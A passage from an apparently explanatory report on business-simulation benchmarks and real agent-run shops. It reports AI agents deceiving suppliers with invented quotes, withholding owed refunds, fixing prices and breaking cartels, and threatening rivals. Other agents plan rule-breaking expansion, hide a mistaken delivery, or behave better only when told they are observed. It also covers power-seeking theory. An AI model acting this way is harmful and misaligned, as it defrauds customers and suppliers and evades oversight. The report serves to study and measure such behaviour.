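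Some of these failures had little to do with taking risks. Across the 90 runs, agents started 177 days overdrawn, and on 66 of those days they could have covered the shortfall by withdrawing money already in their platform account. No tool shows how many days in a row an agent has been overdrawn, so agents have to keep count themselves.

Earlier mistakes also persist through a store's stock and reputation. Late shipments and returned goods reduce a store's reputation, and a store with the lowest rating receives only 15% of the demand it would have with the highest. Closing and reopening the store does not help, because its reputation restarts at the bottom. Unsold goods incur storage fees, and an agent that closes a store and liquidates the remaining stock recovers only 10% of the purchase price. In one run, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus filled four stores with stock in January, never sold enough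 of it, and went bankrupt in May.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, ¥1.43 million, followed by Claude Fable 5 with ¥805,000. Qwen3.5-Plus averaged ¥1,100 and went bankrupt in four of its five runs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each went bankrupt twice, but GPT-5.5's other runs were profitable enough to give it the third-highest average, ¥702,000.

Luck with suppliers explains little of these differences. In Vending-Bench, a language model decides how suppliers respond, so the same offer can receive different answers. Fan and colleagues instead use fixed rules for suppliers' prices and decisions, and a language model only writes the messages, so two runs with exactly the same actions end with the same amount of money.

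Fan and colleagues compare their work with two other simulations from 2026 that use real commercial data. RetailBench covers 180 days in a supermarket and measures agents against an oracle, a reference player that has information the agents lack. MerchantBench covers a year of online selling, in which suppliers appear at random. Neither includes haggling or dishonest suppliers, so agents can lose money through poor stocking and pricing but not to supplier fraud.

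### Fines that grow with each offence

Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, built a marketplace with a penalty that increases each time the agent repeats a mistake. Pan was an intern at Alibaba, and the other developers work there. The agent has $80,000 and 30 simulated days to buy goods and sell them to businesses in several countries, in competition with 60 scripted sellers. Some products need a permit before the agent can sell them in a particular country. For the k-th sale without a permit, the fine is

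fine = max($500, 15% of the order's value) × min(k, 5).

With small orders, the fines are therefore $500, $1,000, $1,500, $2,000 and then $2,500 for each later sale. The fines for ten such sales total $20,000, a quarter of the starting capital. The agent can avoid them by checking the rules and applying in time, though this involves a fee and a delay, so this part of the simulation tests prudence fairly directly.

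Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 paid no fines. MiniMax M2.5 made an average of 22.7 illegal sales per run and paid $51,750 in fines. DeepSeek V4 Pro paid $39,650 and finished, on average, $39,196 below its starting capital. Without the fines, it would have roughly broken even if nothing else had changed.

The final score is the agent's cash plus 97% of the money buyers owe it and 85% of the cost of its unsold goods, minus its debts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, $188,488, although it finished one of its ten runs below $80,000. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $168,867, with no run below $80,000. MiniMax M2.5 came last with $20,856. Besides its fines, it lost money by ignoring differences in delivery costs and tariffs between countries. In one run, 98 of its 142 orders brought in less than they cost to supply.

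Overstocking is easier to recover from here than in E-Commerce Bench, because the agent can immediately sell goods back for 85% of their cost. In one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash on day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It sold off slow-moving products, paused its advertising and passed freight and tariff costs on to its buyers. All ten GPT-5.5 runs finished above the starting capital.

Pan and colleagues also trace each gain or loss to the decisions that produced it. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash calculated the full cost of delivering a product to Brazil and made a margin of 31.5%. For another product, it underestimated the delivery cost and made a loss of 37%. A single final score would combine the good decision with the bad one. The software can also save the complete state of a business and restart it from that point with a different decision or model, so evaluators can estimate how much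 an early mistake cost by the end of the run.

To estimate the opportunities that agents missed, Pan and colleagues wrote trading strategies and measured how much money each model invested. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max invested only 22% of its starting capital but lost money in all ten runs. Fines, which averaged $25,000, made up most of the loss. The model was reluctant to invest but careless about permits, so low spending is a poor guide to how careful an agent is in other respects.

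### Separating prudence from competence

| Simulation | Start and length | Best model | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| YC-Bench | $200,000, one year | Claude Opus 4.6, average $1.27 million | 14 of 36 went bankrupt |
| CEO-Bench | $1 million, 500 days | Claude Fable 5, best run $12.6 million | 25 of 48 went bankrupt |
| E-Commerce Bench | ¥100,000, 365 days | GPT-5.6 Sol, average ¥1.43 million | 10 of 90 went bankrupt |
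| Business Arena | $80,000, 30 days | Gemini 3.1 Pro, average $188,488 | 76 of 150 ended below the starting capital |

The bankruptcy rates depend heavily on each simulation's fixed costs and on the models its developers chose, so they are weak evidence of which design requires more prudence. Even within one simulation, a few runs give only a rough estimate of the risk. A model with a one-in-three chance of bankruptcy in each run will survive three runs in a row about 30% of the time. Pan and colleagues ran each model ten times in the same market and found that 35% of the variation in final scores came from differences between runs of the same model.

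Avoiding bankruptcy is also a low standard. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 survived all three of their runs in CEO-Bench, but the best of those nine runs ended with $365,000, little more than a third of the starting money. Fan and colleagues use a more sensitive measure, the largest fall in an agent's assets as a share of their peak. It averaged 14% for Fable 5 and 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Five models lost more than half their peak assets, including all four that ever went bankrupt. This measure also detects an agent that grows rich, loses most of its money and survives. It cannot show whether the agent took a foolish risk or was bad at choosing stock.

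An agent that did nothing in YC-Bench would use up its starting money in about five months, because the published salary ranges imply a payroll of roughly $45,000 a month. An agent therefore has to accept some risk to survive, and the prudent choice is to take a manageable number of good contracts.

In Business Arena, the fixed cost is $200 a day, so an idle shop would finish with about $74,000. Six of the 15 models averaged less than that. In E-Commerce Bench, the daily fees start only when the agent opens a store, so an agent that never opened one should still have about ¥100,000 at the end of the year. Three of the 18 models averaged less. In CEO-Bench, an idle company would probably pay for little except basic server capacity. How many models it would have beaten depends on that cost, but 13 of the 16 finished even their best run with less than the starting $1 million. These comparisons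 show which models did worse than they would have by doing nothing, but not whether they lost the money through recklessness or ordinary incompetence.

In CEO-Bench, a simple program that doesn't use a language model finished with $15.8 million, more than any model in any run. It keeps prices and usage limits constant, concentrates advertising and product development on a few groups of customers, and adjusts server capacity to recent use. However, the program had an advantage, because Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations and keeping the best, while a model starts each run without having seen the market before.

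The best strategy that Pan and colleagues wrote for Business Arena earned $436,195, more than twice the best model's average, using only information that the agents can obtain. It estimates demand for each product in each country and updates the estimates as sales come in. It also keeps a cash reserve, limits how much it invests in any one product, and starts with small trials, expanding only those that succeed. A cautious strategy can therefore earn high profits in this market, but the published comparisons do not show how much of the profit depended on the reserve, because the strategy also prices products and estimates demand better than most models do.

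**Cash reserves.** The E-Commerce Bench results seem less favourable to caution. Three models kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. Among the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the two that earned the most held the smallest reserves on average. They may have survived with little cash because they sold their stock quickly enough to replace it. Fan and colleagues conclude that a large reserve improves survival but limits growth. Slow growth could also explain the large reserves, since a model that finds few good purchases will have more cash left over.

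**Dishonest counterparties.** About a quarter of the suppliers in E-Commerce Bench are fraudulent, but the share of spending that goes to them has little connection with profit. Claude Opus 4.7 spent only 0.12% of its purchasing budget with them and finished in the middle of the ranking, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent 18.5% and made the most money. The models contacted fraudulent suppliers about equally often, but careful models more often walked away from the negotiations. Opus 4.7 placed an order after 4% of these contacts and GPT-5.6 Sol after almost 32%.

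GPT-5.6 Sol was careless, but most of the frauds are mild enough for a skilled seller to absorb the losses. Some suppliers overcharge but stay within the range of prices that honest suppliers quote, and others deliver only 60 to 70% of the goods. Similarly, in YC-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 12 contracts from adversarial clients and failed all of them, but it completed enough other work to average $394,000 and never went bankrupt. To measure prudence, a simulation therefore needs either losses too large for a skilled agent to absorb or a separate count of careless decisions.

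The agents in E-Commerce Bench also did not become more careful after being cheated. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers accounted for a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. Of the 1,141 deals that agents made with these suppliers, 943 were for an item that the agent negotiated with the same supplier at least twice. Learning from fraud is difficult partly because no message identifies the supplier of a defective batch, and goods from several suppliers may be mixed in the warehouse. But the models also made little use of the notes where they could have recorded their suspicions. Only 2.1% of their tool calls involved these notes, and Qwen3.5-Plus never wrote one.

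## Final wealth as the score, and how competing agents pursue it

The losses in the previous sections mostly fell on the agent itself, when it paid a fraudulent supplier or bought stock it could not sell. An agent can also make money by causing losses to others, and whether this helps or hurts its score depends on what they do later in the run. Most of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, the multiplayer version of Vending-Bench 2, where agents can deceive rivals as well as suppliers and customers.

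### What a final balance leaves out

In February 2026, a simulated customer of Claude Opus 4.6 bought an expired Snickers bar and asked for a refund. The model agreed, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Inc., a business magazine, gives the amount of one such refund as $3.50. Keeping the money raised the final balance by that amount. The customer's loss affects the score only if the simulation makes the customer respond, such as by buying elsewhere or warning others.

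Suppose this customer will bring in $1 of profit each week if the agent pays the refund, but won't return if it refuses. With four or more weeks left, refusing costs more than $3.50, so an agent that maximizes only its balance should pay. With three weeks or fewer left, it should keep the money. If simulated customers never react to a refusal, it should keep the money all year.

The simulations differ in how they penalize poor service. In CEO-Bench and E-Commerce Bench, it lowers a company's reputation and reduces later demand. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in one run of Vending-Bench Arena, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty.

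Lying to suppliers can also raise the balance. Andon Labs found that in one solo run, Claude Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for soda at $1.00 a can, was refused, and paid $1.35. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00. The new supplier matched this invented price, which would save $350 on an order of 1,000 cans.

Price-fixing has a similar effect. If the agents running the machines at one location agree to charge more for water, the extra money customers pay counts as profit. An agent's final balance therefore includes both money earned by selling people what they wanted and money obtained by deceiving or overcharging them.

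A score that allows misconduct would matter most in training. If a developer used the final balance as the reward, the training algorithm would reinforce whatever the more successful runs had in common, including unpaid refunds if those helped. Andon Labs' games are only tests, so they can show that a score allows misconduct but not that training on that score produces it.

### Why many goals favour money and options

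Money is useful for many purposes, so agents with different goals may all have reason to acquire it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves a formal version of part of this idea. It defines the power of a state, roughly, as the best result an agent can get from that state, averaged over many possible goals.

Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left branch leads to one final state and the right branch leads to a choice of three. Each of the four final states has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each possible set of rewards represents a different goal. The average reward is 1/2 on the left and 3/4 on the right, where the agent can take the best of three. The highest of the four rewards is equally likely to be in any of the final states, so turning right is the best choice for three quarters of the possible goals. Bankruptcy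 resembles the left branch because it leaves the agent with only one outcome, so staying solvent is better for most goals.

The theorem extends this reasoning to larger environments with a certain symmetry, in which one choice leaves the agent with equivalents of all the options the other offers, plus more. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many of the possible rearrangements of those rewards favour the choice with more options as favour the other. The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent can see its full state, and that the agent plays optimally.

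The paper gives a counterexample showing that the result is not true by definition. In a small environment, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of only 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of the possible goals. This can happen because reaching the state with more options can take extra steps. Turner repeats the example in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and notes that actions which tend to gain power do not always tend to be optimal.

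The theorem may not apply to trained language models. They are far from optimal, as the bankruptcies in the previous section show, and they see only part of their environment. Their goals also come from training and instructions, not from a random draw, so a result about most possible goals may not hold for the few these models have. Cash and spare options would still plausibly help with most of the jobs companies are likely to give an agent, but that depends on the jobs and does not follow from the theorem.

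Vending-Bench cannot settle the matter, because its agents are told to make money. A better test would give them another goal, such as serving as many customers as possible, and measure whether they still hoarded cash or tried to control their rivals. Andon Labs also uses "power-seeking" more loosely than Turner does, for example to describe an agent trying to dictate a competitor's prices.

### The rules of Vending-Bench Arena

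In the Arena, each agent runs its own vending machine next to its competitors' machines. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents can email each other, trade goods and send money. In the summer of 2026, the machines were on a busy tourist street in a simulated San Francisco. According to Inc. Russia, the agents knew that their rivals were also AI systems but not which models they were, because each used a human name.

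Customers almost always buy from the machine with the lowest prices, so an agent that charges slightly more than its neighbours can lose most of its sales. This gives the agents a strong incentive to agree on prices, but also to break the agreement by undercutting each other.

An agent can report a rival to the management for unfair behaviour. In the summer games, every report received an automatic reply that the management might or might not act on it. The management never did, so any punishment had to come from the other agents, who could refuse to trade with the rival or cut their own prices.

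TechRepublic describes the agents' mission as making more money than the other models. An agent that takes this literally gains as much on a rival by making the rival lose $100 as by earning $100 itself. It also has less reason to keep a price agreement, since an agreement that adds the same amount to every balance leaves the ranking unchanged. Under such an agreement, it can move ahead only by secretly charging less than the agreed price or by leaving a competitor out of the deal.

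### Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8

In February 2026, Andon Labs ran Opus 4.6 five times alone and also entered it in the Arena. There it persuaded a rival to join it in charging $3 for bottled water and congratulated itself when the price rose. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so. When another machine ran out of KitKats, Opus 4.6 raised its own KitKat price by 75%. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* adds that the model deceived suppliers about its purchase history, and Inc. quotes a list from Andon Labs that includes lies about exclusivity.

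These actions are not equally serious. Shops often raise a price when a competitor sells out, and the customer can still decline to buy. Telling a customer that a refund is on its way and then keeping the money is fraud in most places, even if the amount is small.

Opus 4.7 behaved in much the same way when Andon Labs tested it against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty products. Opus 4.7 paid none of them and GPT-5.5 paid them all, yet GPT-5.5 finished with more money. Opus 4.7 also invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. GPT-5.5 did join price cartels, but the comparison still shows that an agent can win the Arena while paying refunds and being honest with suppliers.

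In May, Andon Labs reported better conduct from Opus 4.8. It found none of the false refund promises or attempts to control competitors that it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one case, it noticed that the agents had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour and considered whether collusion could get it reported. It concluded that the rules did not forbid coordinating prices, agreed to do so and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It frequently threatened a price war when other agents charged less than the agreed price.

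At other times, Opus 4.8 turned down deals, usually citing the consequences. It skipped one agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour, but the two explanations predict different behaviour. An agent that behaves well because it fears a penalty should stop once it learns that there won't be one. In the Arena, it could learn this from a few unanswered reports, whereas an agent with an ethical objection would have no reason to change.

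Opus 4.8 lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena, but not necessarily because it behaved better. Among other mistakes, it charged far more for Coke than its rivals did and kept the price high after sales had stopped, which it called "premium positioning".

### Fable 5 and the cartels

Claude Fable 5 played five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in June and finished behind both. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 proposed price agreements in these games. Opus 4.8 accepted them, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for goods so that it could control the supply, and it lied to a supplier about having a lower quote.

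Five games are too few to compare how often models collude, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations that it uses internally. Fable 5 formed a cartel in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to make a deal. This does not explain the whole difference, because Fable 5 proposed or discussed coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8 even after accounting for the total number of emails.

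In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a price-fixing agreement with a competitor and suggested calling it "market stabilization". On another occasion, it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model cares more about whether others could easily detect an action than about how much real-world harm it would do. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes an example consistent with this, in which Fable 5 told another agent that it would not agree to fix prices while privately planning to match that agent's prices. But matching a competitor's published price without an agreement is often legal, so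 Fable 5 may simply have known where the legal boundary was.

### Eleven broken agreements

In July, Opus 5 played six games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in every game. It also broke 11 agreements with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just announced Opus 5 as the model with the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent releases. Both findings can be correct, since a model that deceives less on average across many tests may still deceive often in a competitive business game.

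GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first agreement that failed. It asked its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, which would leave a profit of 65 cents on a wholesale price of $1.50. Once they had agreed, it charged $2.14. Opus 5 sold no water overnight and lowered its price to $2.14 the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

Such agreements break easily because an agent can gain a lot at once by slightly undercutting the others. Suppose three machines share 30 sales a day. At $2.15, each sells ten bottles and makes a profit of $6.50. If one machine charges $2.14 while the others keep to the agreement, it sells all 30 bottles and makes $19.20 that day, $12.70 more than before. If the others then copy its price, each machine makes $6.40 a day, so the agent that broke the agreement loses only ten cents a day from then on. If they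 instead cut prices until nobody makes a profit, it loses $6.50 a day, which cancels its gain after two days. Keeping the agreement is therefore the better choice only when the others are willing to punish the agent for long enough, at a cost to themselves, and when enough of the year remains for them to do it.

Opus 5 also pressured its competitors by selling them goods wholesale and offering discounts only if they kept their retail prices at levels it chose. If they refused, it threatened a price war. It planned to install a second machine, although the rules allowed only one. At one point, it identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements, but it later proposed dividing the products among the sellers or setting minimum prices.

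Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 never lied directly to customers but deliberately ignored people who were entitled to refunds. It paid $8.54 in refunds across the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, or about $109 a game. That average was 1.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's final balance of roughly $7,400. Opus 5 finished with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. If Opus 5 owed a similar amount in refunds, ignoring those customers saved it about $108 a game, and it still finished about $400 behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Refunds were a small expense in these games, so withholding them had little effect on the score.

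### The games of September 2026

The next generation of models behaved differently. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times in its reasoning and decided against it each time. Andon Labs reports that it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, which Andon Labs had not previously seen a GPT model do, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. GPT-6 Astra, which led the solo version, never lied. xAI's Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds. When suppliers mistakenly sent it the same order twice, it hid the extra delivery and wrote in its notes that this was its policy.

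| Arena round | Games | Result | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 5 | Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 proposed them all, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 refused |
| July 2026 | 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | All three models took part |
| September 2026 | 4 | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | None |

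Misconduct has no consistent relationship with success in these games. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in June and came last. Opus 5 broke the most agreements in July and came second. GPT-6 Sol cheated its suppliers in September and won three of the four games. But the models also differ in their skill at buying, pricing and stocking, and the number of games is small. To measure how a lie or a broken promise affects final wealth, researchers would have to replay saved games with and without it, which the Business Arena software can do for its own market.

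The counts also depend on how Andon Labs defines a lie. Models often misremember prices, so a false statement counts only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule avoids counting memory errors as lies, but it may miss some lies by agents that have lost the relevant records and don't write down their intentions.

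Suspicion of others can be costly too. Claude Fable 5.2, a later model, ranked only 12th in the solo version in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the model suspected customer complaints of being test questions and doubted that its trading partners were real. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices. Small orders limit what an agent can lose to a dishonest supplier, but over a whole year the higher prices can cost more than a few frauds would.

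### Were the agents only following orders?

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after one year (quoted in Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). An agent that lies to a supplier may therefore be following its instructions, and a developer who asks for ruthless play should not be surprised by it. Similarly, people bluff in poker and betray each other in board games without being dishonest in ordinary life.

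The instruction probably explains some of the behaviour, but models have responded to it very differently. GPT-5.5 paid every refund in its games against Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected collusion. Fable 5 would fix prices but not commit insurance fraud. The models must have interpreted "whatever it takes" differently, so the games measure where each model decides to stop. Opus 5's plan for a second machine is also hard to explain as obedience, because it would have broken one of the rules.

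A more direct test would run the same games with a different instruction, such as to make as much money as possible while dealing honestly. The closest evidence comes from another environment, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which studies AI systems that manage other AI systems. TechRepublic reports that explicitly telling the managers not to coerce the systems they manage reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. If the Arena agents responded similarly, a sentence or two of instructions would eliminate much of their misconduct.

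peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried an even smaller change. The test gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and added one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The author describes the work as tentative, since it took only a couple of days. The line did not forbid anything, so the improvement may last only while the model expects someone to examine its conduct.

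Obedience would be only partly reassuring, because companies do tell agents to maximise profit and will not always list everything the agents must not do. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs doubts that the game setting excuses the results. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can. Andon Labs nevertheless treats the findings as individual observations and does not claim that they are a reliable ranking of the models.

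### Other ways to score a run

The simplest change is to subtract what the agent owes from its score. Business Arena already deducts debts from its final score, and a vending simulation could do the same with valid refund claims and goods received but not paid for. An agent that ignored a $3.50 refund would then have the same score as if it had paid. This may not be enough, because paying a refund takes a few steps and some tokens, and an agent that gains nothing by paying may not do it. If the score deducted 1.5 times the value of each unpaid claim, ignoring the refund would cost the agent $1.75.

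The simulation would have to determine which claims are valid. This is easy for an expired chocolate bar that it generated itself, but harder for a vague complaint written by a language model. If it treated every demand as a debt, it would punish an agent for sensibly refusing a dishonest customer. Even an accurate list of debts would not include the supplier's loss from an invented quote or the higher prices that customers paid because of a cartel, since neither creates a bill.

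Those cases need limits on conduct. A grader could search the agent's emails for lies and price agreements, then fine the agent or disqualify the run. A fine deters a calculating agent only if it is large enough to offset the lies the grader misses. If an invented quote saves $350 and the grader detects half of such lies, the fine has to exceed $700. Disqualification is a stronger deterrent at first, but an agent that believes it has already been disqualified has no further reason to behave well.

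Rules of this kind can also lead agents to misbehave in ways the grader does not check. A ban on price agreements would not catch an agent that quietly matches its rivals' prices, as Fable 5 planned to do. The risk is greater in training than in testing, because a reward that depended partly on whether the agent's written reasoning revealed a lie could teach the model to lie without mentioning it there. Andon Labs' definition, which uses both the facts in the context and the model's reasoning, is therefore safer for measuring behaviour than as a training reward.

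A hidden or random end date addresses a different problem, which is that agents have less reason to cooperate as a known end date approaches. In the refund example, the customer was worth $1 a week, and the agent stopped paying refunds in the last three weeks. Suppose instead that the run always has a 90% chance of continuing for another week. The agent can then expect nine more weeks at any point, so the customer is worth $9 and paying the refund is always better. The same uncertainty would make breaking price agreements riskier, because the other agents might have time to retaliate. This would help honest suppliers and customers, but it would also help cartels survive.

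Keeping the end date secret is harder than making it random. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 remembered parts of the demand formula from the original paper. A model that knows the benchmark this well may also know that a run lasts a year, whatever its instructions say. An uncertain end date also gives an agent no reason to pay unless somebody reacts when it doesn't. Uncertainty would not have changed Opus 5's calculation about refunds, because Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for ignoring them.

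## Shops that agents run with real money

In a real shop, a cheated customer can complain, stay away or warn colleagues, whether or not a designer has programmed a penalty, and no reset brings back lost money. Andon Labs started in 2025 with a single office fridge, and by 2026 its agents were managing a boutique and a café with human employees. All of the models were trained before they took over, so these pilots, like the simulations in the previous sections, test the models rather than train them.

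### The fridge at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment, and its customers were Anthropic's employees. Andon Labs, which ran the project with Anthropic, had already tested models in a simulation called Vending-Bench, and the two companies wanted to see how those results carried over to the physical world.

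The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, a stricter rule than in Vending-Bench, which allows ten days of unpaid fees. It could search the web, send emails, change checkout prices and talk to customers on Slack. It also kept notes on things like its balance and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context.

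People did all the physical work. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee, and the agent could ask them questions for free. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its emails were never sent outside the experiment. The customers and their payments were real.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for dangerous items. It was worse at making money. A customer offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

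On 31 March, the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after wrongly deciding that somebody had altered it as an April Fool's joke. It recovered much faster than agents did from most breakdowns in Vending-Bench. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or what ended it.

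### Metal cubes and returning discounts

The shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense and expensive metal, and others soon wanted metal cubes too. Claudius had quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost. It also gave at least one cube away.

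Claudius also lost money through discounts. It gave codes to customers who asked for them and let many others use these codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also offered Anthropic staff 25% off, a discount at which any product marked up by less than a third sells at a loss. One employee questioned this offer because staff made up 99% of Claudius's customers, which made it a price cut for nearly everyone. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after further discussion, announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

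Claudius did not recover the money it lost on the cubes and discounts, yet it kept making similar mistakes. Its weights did not change during the month, so a past loss could affect a later decision only if it appeared in Claudius's recent messages or notes and Claudius took it into account. It announced a plan to abolish discounts, but the checkout system did not enforce the plan. Claudius may also have quoted prices without knowing they were below cost because, until the second phase, the inventory system did not always show what an item had cost.

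The bankruptcy rule helped little because it took effect only when the balance fell below zero. Until then, selling a cube too cheaply only reduced the balance.

Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant also contributed. In a shop, the person asking for help often wants a lower price. This would explain why Claudius readily agreed both with the employee who criticised the discounts and with the people who asked for them. But eagerness to please cannot explain every such lapse, because in YC-Bench Claude Sonnet 4.6 also broke its own rule almost at once, with no customer pressing it.

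For the near term, Anthropic proposed stronger instructions, regular reviews of how the business was doing, better search tools and a customer database. For the longer term, it suggested reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions and discourages selling heavy metals at a loss.

That proposal does not specify how to calculate the reward. A reward based only on the final balance would not single out the purchase of the cubes. Trainers could instead penalise each sale below cost as it happens, which would pinpoint the mistake but also punish an agent for selling milk at a loss the day before it expires. In both cases the algorithm would need many attempts, and an office fridge provides only one, so most of the training would have to take place in a simulation.

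### What helped in the second phase

For the second phase, Anthropic again used models it had not trained specifically to run a shop. According to *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), it switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave them better tools and instructions. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to the offices in New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but the shop still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

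Anthropic made many changes at overlapping times, so readers cannot tell from the rise in profits how much each one contributed. The customers, who were Anthropic's employees, were also beginning to tire of asking for discounts.

Anthropic considers required procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before replying. Its quotes tended to have higher prices and longer waits, but they were more realistic. Claudius was giving up some quick sales to avoid losses, but it did so because its operators had told it to, not because earlier losses had taught it to be careful.

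Several tools removed risks without requiring better judgement from Claudius. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for an item. Payment links let Claudius collect the money before ordering a special item, so a customer could no longer request something expensive and then refuse to buy it. A customer database kept track of orders and suppliers. Anthropic does not give separate figures for the effects of these tools.

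The chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's requests for leniency. After it started, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests and approved about eight times as many.

Whether the shop saved money by giving 80% fewer discounts but three times as many refunds depends on the size of each discount and refund. If it had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 each month, discounts would have fallen from $200 to $40 and refunds would have risen from $100 to $300, so it would have given away $40 more a month. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash, its chief executive. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, and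 the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, was more successful. Many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks this was partly because the agent had a clearly separate job, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink.

The agents remained easy to mislead. An employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, and both Claudius and Cash were ready to sign. Under a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the shop would have owed $60 if the price had risen to $0.80, and more if it had risen further. Another employee then told them about a 1958 American law that bans such onion contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to act as its security officer.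 The pay was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

### Customers who try to break the shop

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Its *Safety Report* (2025) gives their total sales as more than $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in to help.

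The report's most expensive example began with a "Happy Hour" promotion, in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. He ended up with about $49,000 in credit without paying anything, which Andon Labs describes as a direct loss of that amount. During the same promotion, the agent agreed to sell another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

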